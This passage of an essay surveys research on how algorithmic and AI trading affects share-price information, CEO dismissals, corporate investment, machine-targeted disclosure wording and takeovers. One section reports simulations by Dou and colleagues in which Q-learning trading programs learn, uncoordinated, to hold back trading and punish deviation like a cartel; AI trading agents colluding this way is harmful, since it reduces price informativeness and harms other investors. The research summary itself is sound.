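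A capable model could look for the answers anyway. In Intelligent Alpha's test, models already receive the filings and call transcripts that contain such facts, and a customer could tell her agent to read them first. Cheap research of this kind might let small shareholders do what only a blockholder could afford to do before. At present, though, it may cost them more than it saves. A data service at $10 a month costs $120 a year, or about 7% of an average agent account. If the customer holds $170 of one company and her agent sells before a 30% fall, she saves $51.

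Free filings and a cheap model would change that calculation, but the customer would still have to ask for the research and allow the agent to act on it. The agent could object only by selling, because the trading tools Robinhood listed let it place orders but not vote her shares.

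## Testing whether prices still carry new information about companies

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that share prices cannot reflect everything investors know. An investor who spends money studying a company has to earn it back by trading before the price reflects what she learned. If the price reflected it at once, she would lose that money. She and other investors would then stop studying companies, and prices would have no new information to reflect.

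Suppose a fund owns a million shares in a supermarket chain and spends £100,000 interviewing the chain's suppliers. It learns that the managers have been paying them late to hide a shortage of cash. If the fund can sell its shares for an average of 30p more than they will fetch once the news is public, the interviews save it £300,000. But fast trading programs may detect its selling from the first few orders and sell ahead of it. If that cuts the fund's advantage to 8p a share, it saves only £80,000, which is less than the interviews cost. The programs make the price reflect the late payments sooner, but they also give the fund less reason to pay for such research again.

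Algorithmic trading can speed up price discovery, in which trading brings information about a company into its share price, and still leave prices with less information in them. Shareholders' power to sell puts pressure on bad managers only if someone learns that they run the company badly and the resulting sale moves the price. Studies of algorithmic trading that seem to contradict each other often measure only one of these two conditions.

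### How quickly prices absorb news

The evidence in favour of algorithms mostly concerns speed. In 2014, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan separated lasting changes in share prices from temporary errors. They found that high-frequency traders help price discovery by trading in the direction of the lasting changes and against the errors, according to the summary in *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021).

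For example, a pension fund's large sell order might briefly push a share worth £10 down to £9.95. A high-frequency trader that buys at £9.95 helps to correct the error. If an interest rate cut then raises the share's value to £10.05, a trader that buys at £10 moves the price towards its new level. The trader noticed a dip with no apparent cause in the first case and reacted to public news before others did in the second. It did not discover anything new about the company in either case.

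Speed of this kind helps exit at the last step. Once an informed fund starts to sell, fast traders may move its information into the price within seconds. But they depend on someone else's research and can take part of the reward for it, as the supermarket example shows.

### Whether investors still look for news

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, tested whether this loss of reward shows up in prices. Companies announce their results on scheduled dates, so a researcher can measure how much of the news was already in the price. Weller used the price jump ratio, which is the price change around the announcement divided by the total change from about a month earlier until just after the announcement, excluding market-wide movements. A low ratio means investors had worked out most of the news in advance.

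Suppose a share falls from £10 to £9 over this period because profits turn out to be poor. If it had fallen to £9.40 before the announcement, the remaining 40p is 40% of the total fall, so the ratio is 0.4. If it had fallen only to £9.80, the remaining 80p gives a ratio of 0.8. The measure works only for announcements with a large enough total price change, because dividing by a change close to zero gives a meaningless number.

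Across 54,879 observations, each covering one share in one quarter, Weller found that the amount of information in prices fell by 9% to 13% for each one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading. In the example, a 10% loss would mean that 54p of the fall came before the announcement instead of 60p, raising the ratio from 0.40 to 0.46. Yan (2019) reports that companies' investment also responds less to share prices when algorithmic trading is high.

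"Algorithmic trading" has a narrower meaning in this research than in the regulators' definitions. *Tick Size Tolls* (Lee and Watts, 2018) follows Weller in using the term for computer-assisted trading with very short delays. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they estimate it from signs such as a small average trade size, many trades below the standard lot (normally 100 shares), and many orders or cancellations per trade. These signs reflect how programs handle orders. A quantitative fund whose model sells a company's shares once a year would barely affect them, while a discretionary manager who uses an execution algorithm might affect them more. Weller's result is therefore evidence about fast execution and market making, and it can't show what happens when a machine chooses which company to invest in.

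Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because shares that attract fast traders tend to differ from others in size and in how easily investors can trade them. Lee and Watts could get around this by using an experiment run by American regulators. From October 2016, the regulators raised the tick size, the smallest step by which a quoted price can change, from one cent to five for randomly chosen groups of smaller companies. *Tick Size Tolls* gives reasons to expect a wider tick to make speed less valuable and drive some algorithms away.

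In the version published in 2021, Lee and Watts reported that algorithmic trading in these shares declined. Investors also looked up more of the companies' filings before results came out, and prices moved less at the announcement. Random selection makes this the strongest evidence that fast trading discourages research, but a wider tick also changes the cost of trading and the profits of market makers, which may explain some of the effect. The largest companies did not take part.

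This result is in tension with the evidence on the threat of exit. Bharath and colleagues found that companies with large blockholders became more valuable when American exchanges made price steps smaller in 2001. The 2016 experiment partly reversed that reduction in price steps, and investors seem to have done more research. So smaller price steps may make it easier for a blockholder to sell but less worthwhile for her to research when to sell. Neither study measures both effects, so they can't show which is larger.

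A month before an announcement is also a short time in which to judge managers. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016) looked further ahead, testing whether companies that investors valued more highly, given their assets and current profits, later earned more. They found that the prices of large American companies had become better at predicting profits three to five years later. Farboodi and colleagues then split companies by type and found that the improvement was concentrated in large companies that investors expected to grow fast. This leaves out many of the companies where exit could matter most, because a fund can build a 5% stake in a small company much more easily than in a very large one.

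The long-run improvement doesn't refute Weller, because better disclosure and cheaper data could have made prices more informative even if fast trading held back some of the gain.

### When better analysis crowds out private clues

These studies mostly use data from before funds began to use language models, and they focus on speed. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) examines what happens to prices when programs get better at analysis. It is a preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it, and its main results come from theory and simulation.

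In the model, all investors can see the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic indicators. Each also has an imperfect private clue, such as something she heard on a visit to a supplier. A more capable program extracts more from the public record but gives its owner no new private clues. The price balances everybody's orders, including some from people who trade for unrelated reasons, so nobody can work out the clues exactly from the price.

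When an investor's clue becomes one unit more favorable, she wants to hold β/(γv) more shares, where β is the weight she gives the clue in her forecast, v is how uncertain the forecast remains, and γ is how much she dislikes risk. A better analysis of the public record lowers β, because the clue then tells her less that is new. It also lowers v, which encourages her to take larger positions. Shimao proves that, under the model's assumptions, the fall in β has a greater effect than the fall in v when investors first start using the better program.

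A simple case shows why. Suppose γ is 1 and uncertainty is measured by variance. The public record leaves an uncertainty of 1 about the company's condition, the clue's error has a variance of 1, and luck that nobody can forecast adds another 1 to the uncertainty about what the shares will pay. The best weight on the clue is then 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. After she uses the clue, her remaining uncertainty is 1.5, so she buys a third of a share for each one-unit improvement in the clue.

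Suppose a better program cuts the uncertainty about the company's condition to 0.25. The best weight, β, falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, and the remaining uncertainty, v, falls to 1.2, so she buys a sixth of a share. Her forecast has improved, but she trades half as much on the clue that only she has. Without luck, β and v would have fallen in the same proportion, and she would have traded on the clue as much as before.

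Shimao calculates the effect on prices in a model market where 55% of investors switch from trading programs that use only the latest economic indicators to programs that also use three earlier periods of data. The precision of the new information in the price measures how clearly the price separates investors' private news from unrelated buying and selling. It falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when the new programs start trading, then to 2.07 once all investors have retrained their programs on the changed prices, a total loss of 16%.

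Most of the later drop comes from investors who did not upgrade. If only they retrain, precision falls to 1.99, but if only the upgraders retrain, it stays at about 2.27. Prices now contain some of the upgraders' analysis, so an investor with an old program can learn more from the price than before. When she retrains the program, it therefore relies less on her own clue.

### New information and shared analysis

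Prices in this model become more useful to some people even as they lose new information. Shimao separates the two effects with this formula:

I(θ; p | F) = I(θ; p | U) + [I(θ; U | F) − I(θ; U | F, p)]

I measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, θ is the condition investors want to know, and p is the price. F is what a limited observer can extract from the public record, and U is everything a more advanced observer can extract from it. The left side is therefore what the limited observer learns from the price.

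I(θ; p | U) is what someone who had already done the advanced analysis could still learn from the price. This is the new information, and it must come from investors' clues. The expression in brackets is the shared analysis. It compares how much the limited observer would learn from the advanced analysis before seeing the price with how much she would learn from it afterwards. If the price already reflects most of the analysis, she would gain little by doing it herself.

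The table applies the formula to the model market and gives the results in nats, a standard unit of information. The figure for shared analysis is the difference between Shimao's figures for the two observers.

| What the limited observer learns from the price | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| New information | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Shared analysis | 0.18 | 0.33 |
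| Total | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The advanced observer already has the shared analysis, so she learns only the new information from the price, which is about 13% less than she learned before. The limited observer learns about 36% more from the same price. A study testing whether AI had made prices more informative could therefore find that it had if it used a simple forecasting model, and the opposite if it used a powerful one.

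These figures are calculations from one set of assumptions. Shimao also tried 180 variations, and the effects had the same direction in all 147 that produced a stable market meeting the conditions set in advance. In a separate simulation, neural networks learned from market data and then traded. After stronger networks spread, seeing the price improved the limited observer's forecasts by 12.4% more than before, and the advanced observer's by 6.8% less. The benefit to an investor of buying a stronger network fell by 44%, because she could already get part of the same information from prices.

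That last result resembles Grossman and Stiglitz's, with computing in place of interviews. But the model leaves out the choice they cared about most, whether to pay for information, because its investors receive their clues free and the quality of the clues never changes. If a fund expected to trade less on what the suppliers said, it might not pay for the interviews, and prices would lose more than 16%. But once other funds gave up their interviews, a fund that continued would face less competition and could earn more from them. The model can't show how these two effects would balance out.

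### Two tests with real companies

Shimao looked for similar patterns outside the simulations. One test used 58,807 quarterly observations of American companies between 2018 and 2025. A limited statistical model and a richer one each forecast how far a company's next earnings would differ from analysts' expectations. Shimao then added the current share price, market value and latest month's return to both models.

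This extra information reduced the limited model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%. The limited model improved more in seven of the eight years, and the gap remained when Shimao replaced annual accounts with quarterly ones. Real prices seem to save a simple forecaster some of the work of analysing public records. But both improvements are tiny, and the test compares two forecasters in the same market. It has no data on which investors used AI or what private clues they had, so it can't show that AI reduced the new information in prices.

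The same forecasts also give some evidence of what investors already knew. When companies announced their earnings, each point of surprise that only the richer model had predicted went with less than a third as much price movement as each point it had missed. Investors may have made the same prediction and traded on it earlier, or they may have thought this part of earnings mattered less to the company's value. Shimao leaves both explanations open.

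The other test gave two OpenAI language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, anonymous financial accounts from 50 company-quarters. They were also given an invented research note that predicted an earnings surprise of either −0.8 or +0.8 on a standard scale. When the models received the company's past share returns as well, changing the note's prediction from negative to positive raised GPT-5.2's forecast by 1.20 points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 1.13, about 6% less. Without the past returns, the gap between the models was about half as large.

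The theory would predict that a newer model relies less on a private clue, especially when it has more public data. But both models relied on the note more after they received the past returns. In a separate check, the returns did not help a statistical model forecast these companies' earnings. And when Shimao gave the language models another company's returns in 20 earlier cases, most of the gap between the two models remained. So the newer model may simply react differently to a long table of figures. Neither model placed an order, and the result is better evidence of how two products respond to prompts than of how markets behave.

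### Traders who simplify

Ellis, Piccione and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibrium Information Aggregation Under Machine Learning*, also conclude that prices can lose private information, but in their purely theoretical model this happens because traders simplify too much. Each trader sees the price and a private clue and uses a Chow-Liu tree, a 1968 algorithm that reduces the relationships among variables to the strongest links between pairs.

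The algorithm compares three variables (the price, the trader's clue and the company's true value), keeps the two strongest links between them and drops the weakest. If the correlation is 0.95 between price and value, 0.65 between price and clue, and 0.60 between clue and value, it drops the link between clue and value. The trader then believes that her clue adds no information about the company's value beyond what the price already contains, so she ignores it.

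If every trader did this, nobody would trade on private clues, and the market could not balance supply and demand. The price must therefore stay uninformative enough that some traders' algorithms keep the link between clue and value. Ellis and colleagues show that this limits how closely the price can follow value, even when almost no unrelated trading obscures it. In an older model by Martin Hellwig, where traders reason perfectly, the price would reveal nearly all their private information under the same conditions.

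They also argue that the ceiling removes Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox, because a price that never reveals everything always leaves something to gain from research and analysis. This is compatible with Shimao's finding that the benefit of better analysis shrinks as other investors acquire it, since the calculations show it falling by more than half but not disappearing.

The theory compares the algorithm with perfect reasoners, which limits what it can show about replacing people with machines. Human fund managers simplify too, and one who believes that "the market knows best" ignores her clue just as the algorithm does. Chow-Liu trees are also much cruder than the neural networks that funds can buy today. Ellis and colleagues chose the trees partly because doing so let them solve the resulting market exactly.

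### Programs that learn not to compete

Prices can also miss information that traders already have, if those traders limit their trading. In Edmans and Manso's model, competition among blockholders reduces this problem. The price reflects four fifths of a change in the company's value when four informed blockholders compete, but would reflect only half if they acted as one.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulate informed traders that learn to act more like a single trader. The traders are programs that receive an asset's value in each period and choose how much to trade. They use Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates what each possible trade would earn in each situation, tries trades, and updates its estimates from the results. Each program's only other information is the previous period's price and asset value.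 The programs can't communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

The trading programs still earn more than they would if they competed. In markets with little random trading, and where the price can drift some way from the asset's value, the programs learn a version of a cartel's price war. They trade cautiously as long as the price stays near the level that cautious trading would produce. If it moves too far from that level, they all trade aggressively, which reduces everyone's profits. This threat makes it unprofitable for any one program to trade aggressively on its own.

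More random trading makes the strategy unworkable, because a strange price no longer shows that another program has traded too aggressively. The programs then trade cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a bold trade earns £12 or loses £6 with equal chances, an average gain of £3, while a cautious trade always earns £2. A program that loses £6 on its first bold trade may stop making bold trades and never discover that it was unlucky. A program that gains £12 keeps making them, so its estimate of their average gain falls towards £3, and a run of losses can still make it stop. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, so the programs drift towards caution.

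Either way, the programs trade less aggressively on their information. Dou and colleagues find that prices become less informative, mispricing grows, and the market becomes less liquid. An informed blockholder would then have more trouble selling.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about language and perhaps about the law, since a regulator might struggle to punish firms whose programs never agreed to anything. But if informed traders hold back, prices reflect less of what they know, whatever their behaviour is called.

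How often this would happen in a real market is much less certain. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and gave every program the same simple algorithm with the same settings. They say that similarity between the programs contributes to the result but isn't strictly necessary. Real traders may well resemble one another if they build on the same few AI models, but the language models in the Alpha Arena contests traded very differently under identical instructions.

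They also argue that no trader would upgrade to a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. That seems to overestimate traders' patience. A firm that expected a year of extra profit before its rivals caught up might upgrade anyway, and its rivals could then stop holding back too.

### What a seller has to find out

None of these studies measures whether prices reflect how well managers run a company. Weller's study and Lee and Watts's look at whether investors anticipate the next results, but bad management can take much longer to show. A chief executive who overpays for a rival may report higher profits next quarter, because the rival's profits now count as the company's own. Investors could forecast those results perfectly and still not notice that the company overpaid. The three-to-five-year predictions that Bai and colleagues studied are closer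 to what exit requires, but they don't separate good management from a growing industry.

A more direct test would start from mistakes that later became public, such as acquisitions that companies had to write off or cash shortages they had hidden. Researchers could measure how long before the news the share price began to fall, and whether the fall began later where fast traders or AI-run funds were more active.

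The size of the loss of information also matters. In the earlier $100 million example, a single blockholder brought half of the damage into the price, and 30% was enough to deter the manager. A 13% loss, the top of Weller's range, would reduce that half to 43.5%, which would still deter her. If deterring her required 60% of the damage to reach the price, four competing blockholders would be enough, but not if their trading programs had learned to act as one.

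Shimao's distinction between new information and shared analysis is the most useful one for judging which managers have something to fear. If reckless borrowing appears in the accounts, better programs should help the price reflect it, and investors who never studied the company will benefit. The manager's pay then falls even if no blockholder uncovers anything. But while late payments to suppliers remain hidden, the price will reflect them only if somebody asks the suppliers and trades on the answer. In Shimao's model, investors with better programs trade less on new information of this kind.

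Managers also write much of the public record. A program that reads every annual report can find contradictions between them, but it can't interview a supplier whose complaint isn't in any of them. As investors rely more on such programs, managers who want to hide a problem gain more by keeping it out of public documents. Other people also have less incentive to find out about the problem in other ways.

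## Testing whether managers and boards still respond to the share price

Large parts of American corporate and securities law assume that share prices help monitor and discipline managers. Yadav argued in *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets* (2015) that algorithmic trading has made this assumption unsafe.

She argues that traders have a reason to write programs for the short term. They have to set an algorithm's strategy and assumptions in advance, nobody can correct a mistake while it trades in microseconds, and the next few seconds are easier to model than the distant future. Short-term prices reveal little about how well managers use investors' money. Investors who study companies earn less when they trade against these programs, so some give up the research and prices become less informative. Regulators still rely on prices to judge companies.

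Evidence supports some of these steps. Yadav cites research in which aggressive high-frequency traders predicted prices best over three to four seconds. Yan cites later studies in which programs that anticipate other investors' orders raised large institutions' trading costs, and results from Weller and from Lee and Watts suggest that investors do less research as a result. The claim that preset instructions push traders towards the short term is an inference, and it is less convincing now. An agent built on a language model can react to news that its developers never anticipated, and Poesis's agents propose trades for a strategy that aims to hold shares for three years.

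Yadav's conclusion about the law is a larger inference and needs evidence from companies, because less informative share prices weaken the check on managers only if managers and directors respond to them differently.

### Dismissing a chief executive

Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares have done badly. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Affect Forced CEO Turnover?*, tested whether algorithmic trading strengthens or weakens this link. Algorithms put public news into the price quickly, which makes the price a better measure of performance, so boards might rely on it more. They call this the monitoring channel. But if algorithms discourage research, the price contains less information that directors don't already have, such as whether investors think the chief executive suits a changing industry. Through this learning channel,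 boards would rely on the price less.

The researchers estimated algorithmic trading from signs much like Weller's, such as many small trades and frequent cancellations, and ranked companies by a combined score. Their sample covered 1,739 companies between 2012 and 2019, or 11,828 company-years. Boards forced out a chief executive in 3.6% of those company-years.

Performance here means the return on a company's shares over two years, compared with the rest of its industry. In companies with the least algorithmic trading, boards were 15.1 percentage points more likely to dismiss a chief executive whose company ranked in the worst tenth than one whose company ranked in the best tenth. In companies with the most, the difference was 6.6 points, about 56% smaller. If dismissal would cost a chief executive $10 million, falling from the best tenth to the worst would increase her expected loss by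 $1.51 million in the first group and $0.66 million in the second.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The midpoint between 15.1 and 6.6 points is nearly 11, but a simpler version of the model, which ignores differences in algorithmic trading, gives an overall gap of 5.8 points. The fuller version also lets the link vary with a company's size, ownership and other features, so its 15.1-point figure probably doesn't describe a typical company.

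Something other than algorithmic trading might also explain the weaker link between returns and dismissals. Kim and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from Weller that predicts algorithmic trading from the share price. The usual one-cent price step is 0.1% of a $10 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share. Prices of expensive shares can therefore change by smaller percentages, which favours programs that constantly update their orders. Using share prices from before the two-year period, the researchers found that the link was also weaker where predicted algorithmic trading was higher.

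This works only if the earlier price has no other effect on how a board reacts to bad returns. That may not hold. The study compares each company with itself in other years, so a higher earlier price may mean that the shares had been doing well, and directors may forgive two bad years after several good ones.

The randomised 2016 experiment with wider price steps gives better evidence. The wider steps reduced algorithmic trading, and the boards of affected companies became more responsive to share returns when deciding whom to dismiss. Kim and colleagues accept that the experiment may have changed boards' behaviour in other ways.

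Other results also fit the learning channel. The effect was stronger where investors had previously traded more on long-term private information, but not where they had traded more on short-term information. It was also stronger where outside directors seemed to know less about the company, judging by the profits they made on its shares. It didn't vary with the board's independence from the chief executive, which makes it less likely that weak boards were using uninformative prices as an excuse to keep her.

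Martin (2024) discussed the study at a conference, in slides also titled *Does Algorithmic Trading Affect Forced CEO Turnover?*, and questioned whether directors were the ones learning from the price. Shareholders might learn from it instead and press the board to act. Or boards might have tied pay less closely to the share price, weakening its link to the chief executive's effort. Kim and colleagues did find that pay contracts gave less weight to market measures, and more to non-financial ones, where algorithmic trading was higher.

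Whichever of these explanations is right, the threat of exit is weaker, because a low share price is less likely to lead to the chief executive's dismissal. If Martin's explanation about pay is correct, it may also cost her less money. But where algorithms traded more, boards gave more weight to accounting profits when deciding on dismissals, and they held more special meetings. The researchers leave open whether this was enough to prevent bad decisions.

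A co-author's CV on Purdue University's website lists the study as forthcoming in the *Review of Accounting Studies*.

### Investing when the price rises

Managers can also use the share price to decide how much to invest. Investors as a group may know more than a manager does about her competitors, her customers or the economy, so a rising price can be a sign that a new factory would be profitable. Economists use the term "revelatory" efficiency for how much managers can learn from a price. This differs from how well the price predicts a company's value, because an accurate price may reflect only facts that the managers already knew.

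Yan tested whether managers learn less from prices when algorithms trade more, using 12,737 company-years between 2012 and 2017. Yan measured how strongly a company's investment in one year followed its Q (market value relative to assets) in the year before. In a simple comparison, this link was 20% weaker when algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher. When Yan used share prices to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading, as Weller had done, the same increase weakened the link by 35%.

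Suppose a company owns $1 billion of buildings and equipment and its Q rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Under Yan's second estimate, it would invest about $61 million more the next year with average algorithmic trading, but only $39 million more if algorithmic trading were one standard deviation higher. The link between investment and cash flow didn't clearly change with more algorithmic trading. This makes sense if algorithms affect what managers learn from prices but not their other information.

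Companies also performed worse afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading went with a return on assets four percentage points lower the next year and sales growth 12 points lower. These effects are implausibly large for a change in how shares trade, and Yan's method could also explain the lower growth. Yan predicted algorithmic trading from the share price while holding market value constant. Market value is the price multiplied by the number of shares, so a higher price then mostly means fewer shares. A company that has issued new shares to pay for expansion has more shares, and its sales would probably grow faster whatever algorithms did.

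The 2016 experiment supports the finding on investment. In *The Effect of Tick Size on Managerial Learning from Stock Prices*, Ye, Zheng and Zhu compared 1,200 smaller companies with wider price steps with 1,199 that kept the one-cent step. The link between share price and investment strengthened by 58% in the companies with wider steps, mainly where algorithmic trading had fallen most. Managers of the companies with wider steps also revised their spending forecasts more strongly after seeing how investors reacted to them. Companies outside the experiment also began to follow the share prices of rivals with wider steps more closely. Ye and colleagues warn against applying the 58% to large companies, whose managers have better information of their own and so need to learn less from the market.

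Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Trading and Investment-to-Price Sensitivity*. In American data from 1996 to 2019, they found that an average amount of algorithmic trading increased the effect of share prices on the next year's capital spending by 50%. Companies with more algorithmic trading later performed better, and people, rather than programs, downloaded more of their financial reports. To test for causation, they studied the New York Stock Exchange's automation of its quotes, comparing companies listed there with companies on NASDAQ, a rival exchange.

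The two sides partly measured different things. Aliyev and colleagues estimated algorithmic trading from the number of quotes per trade, which is high when market makers constantly update their prices. In Yan's simple comparison, ratios of this kind had no clear effect on investment, but small trades did. Yan cautiously interprets many small trades as a sign that programs are trading ahead of informed investors. When Yan separated the two patterns, only the pattern of many small trades weakened the link between share price and investment.

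Aliyev and colleagues found a similar result for latency arbitrage, which means profiting from prices that are out of date for a fraction of a second. Among 120 randomly chosen shares, those with more opportunities for it had a weaker link between price and investment. Automated market makers may therefore encourage research by making trading cheaper, while programs that take informed investors' profits may discourage it. The balance between these effects may also have changed over time, because automating the exchange's quotes replaced a slower system, while Yan and Ye and colleagues studied a market that was already fast.

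### A price can discipline managers without informing them

The research on investment doesn't directly test the threat of exit. A manager who already knows that she overpaid for a rival learns nothing when the share price falls, but the fall can still cost her a bonus. Ye and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that monitoring relies mainly on information about what managers have already done, while prices guide investment through information about the future. Information about the future can make monitoring harder. If investors expect an industry to boom, for instance, its share prices may rise even if some of its managers have performed badly.

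The most direct evidence on managers' incentives favours algorithms. Bilinski, Karamanou and colleagues (2022) also used the 2016 experiment and concluded that algorithmic trading increases the number and quality of companies' patents. They argue that it makes prices reflect the benefits of innovation more efficiently, which gives managers more reason to innovate. The effect was stronger where managers' pay depended more on the share price, as one would expect if the price influenced them through their pay.

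Accounting research on the same experiment is less encouraging. Ahmed, Li and Xu (2020), in *Tick Size and Financial Reporting Quality in Small‐Cap Firms*, concluded that when algorithmic trading fell, investors who study companies examined the accounts more closely and managers had less incentive to misreport. *The Rise of Machines* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, likewise argues that algorithmic trading helps managers hold back bad news because these investors watch them less closely.

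These findings can all be right. A patent is public, so trading programs can react to it at once, which rewards the manager who funded the research. But someone has to uncover a hidden cash shortage before programs can react to it. Algorithms may therefore strengthen the reward for visible achievements and weaken the penalty for hidden failures. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because they all rely on the same experiment, which covered one group of smaller companies over the same two years. If the wider price steps changed companies' behaviour in some way unrelated to algorithms, all the results could be wrong.

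### Writing for machine readers

If programs do much of the reading of a company's reports, the company may be able to hide a failure from the market by wording it carefully rather than leaving it out.

*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies whether American companies write with machine readers in mind. Programs downloaded companies' annual and quarterly reports 360,861 times in 2003 and around 165 million times in 2016. The researchers measured each company's machine readership by its expected number of machine downloads. This measure is imperfect because a program can download a report without anyone trading on it.

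Companies that expected more machine readers made their reports easier for programs to process. This can help everyone, because programs make fewer mistakes when they can read a table properly. The companies also avoided certain words.

Many programs judge the tone of a report by counting negative words. General dictionaries do this badly because they treat words such as "liability" as negative, even though every set of accounts contains them. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for financial documents, which also let managers find out which words would count against them.

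Cao and colleagues compared companies with more and fewer machine readers before and after the list came out. They also compared words that programs treat as negative with words counted as negative only in dictionaries meant for human readers. For example, words on the new list might fall from 2% to 1.5% of the text in companies with many machine readers, but only from 2% to 1.9% in companies with few. The first group would then have cut them by an extra 0.4 percentage points. If the reason were that its business had improved more, the other negative words should have become rarer too. If they hadn't, the managers probably chose their words with the programs in mind. The researchers found this selective avoidance.

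Executives of companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive and excited, according to software that analyses speech. In an abstract of the study, Cao says that companies changed their tone more when they needed money from outside investors or faced a lower risk of being sued. This suggests that managers weigh the benefit of a more favourable tone against the legal risk of misleading investors.

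None of this proves that the new wording raised anyone's share price, since investors might allow for it. But the finding shows that managers react to machines by changing the information they give the market. Yadav's argument leaves this out, because she was worried about companies receiving worse information from the market. *When a machine is listening, CEOs talk differently* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) warned that writing for machines could spread information better but could also lead to manipulation and collusion.

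Cao also treats the 2018 arrival of BERT, an early language model from Google, as a test of how companies respond to new machine readers. A program that counts words can miss bad news if the writer uses a synonym. A language model uses the whole passage, so a synonym should be less likely to hide the news. Sury's students also use a language model to compare an executive's prepared remarks with her answers to questions.

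Managers can use the same models, though. A finance chief could ask one to write fifty versions of a paragraph about late payments, have another score them as an investor's program might, and publish the highest-scoring version. Every sentence in it could be true. This would work better if many funds used the same few models, because wording that scored well with one fund's program would then score well with the others'.

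### Telling better management from better wording

A manager who fears that an algorithm will sell her company's shares can run the company better, or she can word its reports to make it look better. The threat of exit is useful to shareholders only if it encourages her to run the company better. In the earlier $100 million example, the manager lost $0.5 million in pay when the share price reflected half of the damage, more than the $0.3 million she gained from managing badly. If careful wording keeps half of that information out of the price, she loses only $0.25 million and comes out $0.05 million ahead. Rewording a report is also much easier for her than giving up an acquisition she wants.

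An observer can look for signs that separate the two responses.

| What to check | If managers run the company better | If they mainly change the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Negative words that programs don't count | Become rarer along with the others | Stay as common, or replace the words that programs do count |
| When the wording changes | After the business changes | After a new word list or language model comes out |
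| Answers to unexpected questions | Become as reassuring as the prepared remarks | Remain vague or contradict the prepared remarks |
| Records that managers don't write, such as suppliers' payment dates | Improve | Stay the same or get worse |
| Cash flow over the next few years | Usually improves | Doesn't improve |

No single sign is conclusive. A good manager may also hire someone to polish her reports, and a well-run company that invests heavily in research may have less cash for years. Records from outside the company are the best evidence because they are the hardest for its managers to alter, but they are expensive to collect.

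Investors could test their own programs more cheaply. A fund could have its staff rewrite an old annual report several times without changing any facts, then check whether the program made the same decision each time. If it sold the shares after reading one version and kept them after reading another, managers could influence its decisions through wording alone. The fund could then keep the tone and change a fact, such as doubling the time the company takes to pay its suppliers. A program that sold because of the late payments, however polished the prose, would give managers a reason to pay on time.

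## Judging who decides in a takeover

A chief executive whose directors ignore the share price can still lose her job if a low price attracts a buyer for the whole company. Henry Manne made this argument in 1965 in *Mergers and the market for corporate control*. He treated control of a company as a valuable asset, separate from any savings or monopoly profits a merger might bring. A bidder who buys a badly run company cheaply and replaces its managers keeps the increase in value. Manne thought this gave small shareholders, who do nothing but sell, "both power and protection commensurate with their interest in corporate affairs".

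The argument assumes that share prices closely follow the quality of management. Lehn (1999) notes in *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics* that Manne answered the obvious objection in a footnote. Critics said that far more trades are made without reliable information than with it, and Manne replied that intelligence, rather than ignorance, ultimately determines the price of a share. That intelligence need not be human, since a program that sells because a company's debts are out of control helps a bidder find the company. But programs also move prices for reasons unconnected with management, and a small movement is enough to stop a bid.

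### How $8 on the share price can stop a bid

Suppose a badly run company's shares trade at $80 and would be worth $110 under better managers. A bidder offers $100, a 25% premium, and spends another $4 a share on advisers and loans, so she gains $6 a share.

Now suppose programs that follow price trends buy shares in every company in the industry and lift this company's share price to $88. The same premium would raise the offer to $110, at which the bidder would lose $4 a share, so it doesn't bid. The managers keep their jobs although they run the company no better than before.

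The opposite mistake is also possible. A well-run company worth $110 might trade at $80 because funds sold it to meet withdrawals.

| Per share | Badly run, trades at $80 | Badly run, price lifted to $88 | Well run, price pushed down to $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under the present managers | $80 | $80 | $110 |
| Value under the bidder | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| Offer at a 25% premium | $100 | $110 | $100 |
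| Bidder's costs | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Bidder's gain or loss | +$6 | −$4 | +$6 |

The bidder earns the same $6 from the badly run company and the well-run one, so her profit gives her no reason to care which she buys. At the well-run company, she improves nothing and earns the $6 by buying the shares for less than they are worth.

In this example, a price rise of just over 6%, to above $84.80, is enough to stop the bid. American bidders pay an average premium of about 40%, according to a study of takeovers discussed below. At that premium the offer would be $112, and the company would have to be worth at least $116 under new managers, 45% more than its market price, to cover the bidder's costs. This bidder is unlikely to target a company whose managers waste less than that.

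The premium may stay at 25% because shareholders may treat the market price as the best evidence of what their shares are worth, and because bankers often set premiums by looking at similar deals. If shareholders knew that $88 was too high, they might accept $100, which is still 14% above the market price. But William Schwert found that offers rise almost dollar for dollar with any increase in the price before the bid. If that held here, the $8 rise would take the offer to $108, and the bidder would still lose $2.

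Kang's *The Inefficiency of Hostile Takeovers as a Disciplinary Mechanism* lists causes of both mistakes that have nothing to do with trading programs. Monopoly profits or government subsidies can keep a badly run company's share price high, and managers who publish misleading figures may attract more investors than honest ones do. Well-run companies without such help can then look cheap and become targets. Kang's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it shows that trading programs would be adding errors to a market that already had them.

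### How much a low price attracts bidders

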